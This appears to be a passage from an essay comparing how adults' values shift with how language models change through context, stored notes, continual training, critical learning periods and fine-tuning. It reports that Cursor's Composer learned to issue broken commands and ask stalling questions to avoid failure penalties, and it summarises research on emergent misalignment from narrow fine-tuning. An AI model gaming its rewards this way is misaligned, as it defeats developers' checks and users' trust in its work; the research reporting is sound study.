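The mice come a little closer to caring about something, since they grew to like bedding whose only appeal was its association with company. The gamblers come closer still if they keep betting long after it has stopped being a sensible way to get anything. But craving is only part of what people mean by caring. Someone who cares about honesty usually approves of caring about it and would be sorry to stop, while many compulsive gamblers would be delighted to stop gambling.

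Parkinson's clinics could narrow this gap fairly cheaply by adding a short questionnaire on basic values to routine visits. The patients Corvol and colleagues followed already saw a specialist every year. The questionnaire would show whether people who start a dopamine agonist come to rate pleasure or achievement as more important, and whether those ratings fall back after they stop. If patients gambled more but rated all their values as before, reward would still be changing their cravings at sixty, but not what they consider important.

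## How a deployed language model compares

The Parkinson's patients developed new cravings in their sixties because their brains were still learning from reward. Most language models stop learning from reward when their developers release them. This was still the norm in May 2026, when *What are the real problems of continual learning?* noted that most language models retain nothing from one conversation to the next.

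### Context, stored notes and new versions

A model's answers also depend on its context, meaning its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user supplies. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions on moral dilemmas and risky requests, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and asked again. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its positions and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9%. GPT-5 changed 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it by presenting information.

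Reading had smaller effects. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions after reading texts from the opposing side, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. GPT-5 also acted differently after a debate, making a different choice 40.6% of the time in tasks where the choice of tool implied a position. Some of these changes may come from the ordinary randomness in how models produce text, which is the equivalent of a careless survey answer.

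Such changes last only as long as the text stays in the context. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. Drift within a single long conversation also seems to have a limit. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that models' drift from their original goal levelled off, and that reminding them of the goal reduced it.

Some assistants save notes from earlier conversations and add them to the context of later ones, so a change that would otherwise end with the conversation can last. According to *BeliefShift* (2026), retrieving past interactions greatly improves a model's recall of facts, but its effect on the positions models take is less well understood. Part of the *BeliefShift* benchmark tests whether models change position because of new evidence or only because a user keeps pressing them. Researchers who survey adults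 also have difficulty telling why an answer changed.

The weights change when developers train a new version. An interviewer who asked one brand of assistant the same questions in 2024 and 2026 would probably be questioning two different networks, and might record a sudden and lasting change of view.

### Products that learn from their users

At least one company, Cursor, updates a model's weights while people are using it. According to Daily Dose of DS, Cursor described in March 2026 how it trains Composer, a model in its programming tool. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that the company releases a version, collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from people's use of it, and turns users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights, tests the result and releases it, as often as every five hours. In one comparison,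 Composer's code edits were 2.28% more likely to survive in the user's project, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor has also trained Tab, a model that suggests code, in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours.

The rewards sometimes taught Composer the wrong lesson. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. According to Byrnes, parents' praise can teach the wrong lesson in the same way.

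Composer is a clear exception to the rule that deployed models have fixed weights. It resembles Byrnes's continuous learning in one respect, because reward from its current work keeps changing it. But it learns from all its users together, so any one person has only a tiny influence on its weights, whereas an adult learns mainly from a few dozen people she knows. Cursor also chooses what counts as a reward and can hold back a version that tests badly, while nobody checks an adult's new habits before she starts acting on them.

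### The comparison feature by feature

The settled dispositions model almost exactly describes a language model with fixed weights and no stored notes. Suppose a language model rates its agreement with some statement at about 6 out of 10 in new conversations. If a user argues with it for an hour and it then answers 9, the best guess for its answer in the next new conversation is still 6. The weights are the fixed baseline U, and the context is the passing influence ν. Kiley and Vaisey's φ would be 0.5 for this language model, about the same as for most of their survey questions.

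Adults resemble a deployed model more closely on some subjects than on others. Vaisey and Kiley found that a fixed baseline fitted best in 91% of the combinations of question and panel on trust in other people, 89% of those on gender and 86% of those on civil liberties. But half of the combinations on religious behaviour showed updating, as did 41% of those on social activities such as going to bars. Friends made at church, or a gun in the house, make a change last from outside the brain, much as an assistant's stored notes do from outside its weights. Some of the lasting change in adults' behaviour may therefore be weak evidence about whether their values are still open to change.

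| Feature | Language model in use, late 2026 | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Weights, usually fixed between versions | Settled views, which can move slowly |
| Passing departures | Text in the context | News, moods and temporary company |
| Aids that make a departure last | Stored notes | Possessions, habits and friends |
| What changes the baseline | A training phase that developers run | Ordinary life, in some cases |
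| Pace | No change, then a jump with the next version; every few hours for Composer | Slow on most questions, with rare abrupt changes |
| Source of the reward | Developers choose it | The person's own brain supplies it |

The largest difference is in what changes the baseline. When an East German in her fifties came to want less from the state, ordinary life in united Germany had changed her, without any separate training.

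### Lasting marks from early training

Networks can also go through something like impressionable years during training. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained a network to classify small photographs but blurred them at first, to imitate a childhood cataract. They then trained it on clear pictures for another 160 epochs, or passes through the data. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its error rate was up to three times that of one trained without the blur. A temporary blur did the most damage around epoch 30 and little or none late in training.

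The type of disruption mattered. Networks that began with upside-down pictures or shuffled category labels recovered quickly once the data returned to normal. If values are more like labels than like basic vision, this is a reason to expect them to stay changeable. A man who learned as a boy to call same-sex relations wrong may find it easier to change that judgment than to lose his accent. But nobody has shown that human values are stored like the labels in an image classifier.

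Developers often reduce a network's learning rate, the size of its training steps, as training goes on. Achille and colleagues kept it constant in one experiment, and the critical period remained. The simple update rule can't produce this result because it adjusts a single value. In a network, later learning builds on features learned earlier, so those features can be hard to replace even if the learning rate never changes.

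*Lost but not erased* (2026) applies the same idea to language. Its speech models were trained on one language, then switched abruptly and completely to another, and they kept traces of the first. People adopted from abroad in childhood also keep traces of a language they no longer speak. *Lost but not erased* argues that scientists should assume such effects come from learning alone, unless they are larger than learning can explain. The same test should probably apply to the impressionable-years hypothesis. Young people's experiences may have lasting effects because later learning depends on them, even if the brain does not change at twenty-five.

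The lasting effect of early training also depends on a network's size. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained image networks first on pictures with random labels and then mostly on correctly labelled ones. Small networks ended up worse than networks of the same size that had started with correct labels, even though they no longer reproduced the random labels. Very large networks were nearly unaffected. This is consistent with Achille and colleagues' result, because a network trained on shuffled categories can still learn what cats have in common, whereas one trained on random labels for individual pictures has to memorise the labels.

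Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Some spent the first half of training on computer code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and others on English. All spent the second half mostly on English, and those that had started with something else predicted English text less well at the end. But the models that started with English saw about twice as much of it, which may explain part of the gap. Harwani and Zheng partly address this by noting that the models had largely stopped improving by the end of each half. When they replaced 30% of the training steps with samples of English, the disadvantage shrank in their billion-parameter models.

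### Networks that become harder to teach

Long training can also make a network slower to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) shows that deep networks trained continually with standard methods gradually lose plasticity until they learn no better than a shallow network.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same decline in language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle. After every cycle they trained a copy on Vietnamese, a language new to the model, and measured how quickly it learned. The two smallest models began to learn Vietnamese more slowly after the first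 cycle. An 83-million-parameter model began to slow down only after the seventh, after training on about 280 billion tokens. The largest at first learned Vietnamese slightly faster with each cycle, but it too eventually slowed down.

The decline in the networks' ability to learn is closer to increasing persistence than to impressionable years. It was gradual and, for a model of a given size, began after a certain amount of training. Politically active members of the class of 1965 settled in their views earlier than their inactive classmates, which also fits the idea that experience matters more than age. But the largest network got better at learning before it got worse, which none of the standard hypotheses about adults predicts.

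A network that has lost some plasticity can still be useful. *FIRE* (2026) found that training a language model for longer made it worse at learning from new data, but that wiping its weights and starting again was worse still. Commercial models are much larger than any in these experiments, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues expect size to delay the problem but probably not prevent it. Loss of plasticity has no effect on a model with fixed weights, though it could eventually affect products like Composer that never stop training.

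### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training can quickly change a finished model's dispositions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a narrow set of examples such as insecure code, could lead it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model, on risky financial data raised the share of its answers that evaluators judged misaligned from 0% to 40.7%.

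The fine-tuning may mostly bring out something the model had already learned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in a network's internal activity that seemed to correspond to a misaligned character. When the researchers blocked those directions during fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the same activity to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced broad misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

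The size and stability of the effect are in dispute. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Models at first appeared to recover almost at once after training on a few well-behaved examples, largely because the examples differed in length. With that corrected, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families and sizes, but says the reason narrow training has such broad effects is still contested. Both papers can be right if many models can develop the problem but whether they do depends on the details of the data.

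Adults in the long studies didn't change as abruptly and broadly as a fine-tuned model can. The Norwegian recruits changed quickly, but researchers found the change only in their views of gender, and it didn't last. Nobody measured whether the Parkinson's patients with new cravings also became callous or dishonest. In Hatemi and Verhulst's twins, changes in personality hardly affected political attitudes, so change in one area seems to spread much less in adults than it can in a fine-tuned model.

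The comparison is unfair to the model in one way, because fine-tuning trains it intensively on examples that all push in the same direction, while an adult in a new job still goes home to the same family. The studies of adults could also miss sweeping changes in a few people. Kiley and Vaisey analysed one question at a time, so if a few people changed their minds about nearly everything in the same year, they would appear as a small number of lasting changes on each question.

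### The strongest case for the resemblance

The best argument that an adult resembles a deployed model is that both return to a baseline after most disturbances, and that baseline mostly reflects an earlier period of learning. When an adult's views do change permanently, the change may be in her beliefs rather than her values, and a model can likewise take in new facts through its context or stored notes. Larger changes tend to need an outside force, such as a change of regime or a drug that acts on the brain's reward system, which could be the human equivalent of retraining.

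Some AI researchers also think the line between weights and context is less important than it looks. Byrnes disputed this with commenters on his 2026 post, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, arguing that a model's real understanding has to be in its weights. He predicts that a model whose training data contained no linear algebra couldn't solve hard new problems in the subject, even with textbooks on it in context. His reason is that the concepts build on one another, and the model has to make sense of the textbooks again for each token it produces, with the same weights and in a limited number of steps. A human student, by contrast, changes her brain over weeks of study, until sentences that once meant nothing to her make sense.

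One commenter replied that a model can write explanations into its context and build on them later. He argued that the stored activity from those notes could, in principle, serve the same purpose as updated weights, but conceded that current models are bad at this. Another commenter mentioned methods published in February 2026 that turn a document into a small update to the weights, which would avoid the problem. Nobody reported running the linear algebra experiment, so the exchange leaves Byrnes's prediction untested.

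The debate is about understanding, and it is easy to accept that adults can still come to understand new things, because plenty of people learn mathematics at forty. The impressionable-years hypothesis allows for that because it concerns attitudes. Byrnes's example doesn't show that a person's values are as open to change as her knowledge of matrices.

### The strongest case against it

The best argument against the resemblance is that an adult's baseline can move slowly during ordinary life. The woman whose learning rate falls to 0.02 after the age of 24 would move only about 8% of the way towards new surroundings in four years, which a survey could easily miss, but 41% in 26 years. A model with fixed weights would not move in either period, however many conversations it had. Short panels therefore make the two look more alike than they are. Similarly, if helping friends stopped being rewarding,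 the woman would gradually value it less, but a fixed model whose users stopped thanking it would stay the same.

Over the working life of one model version, the difference in learning is arguably small, because developers usually replace a model long before 26 years have passed, and in a single year the woman would move only 2% of the way. But at the end of that year she carries on from where she is, with whatever her friends and work have taught her. A new version of a model is shaped by what happened to the old one only if its developers choose to train on it, as Cursor does with Composer.
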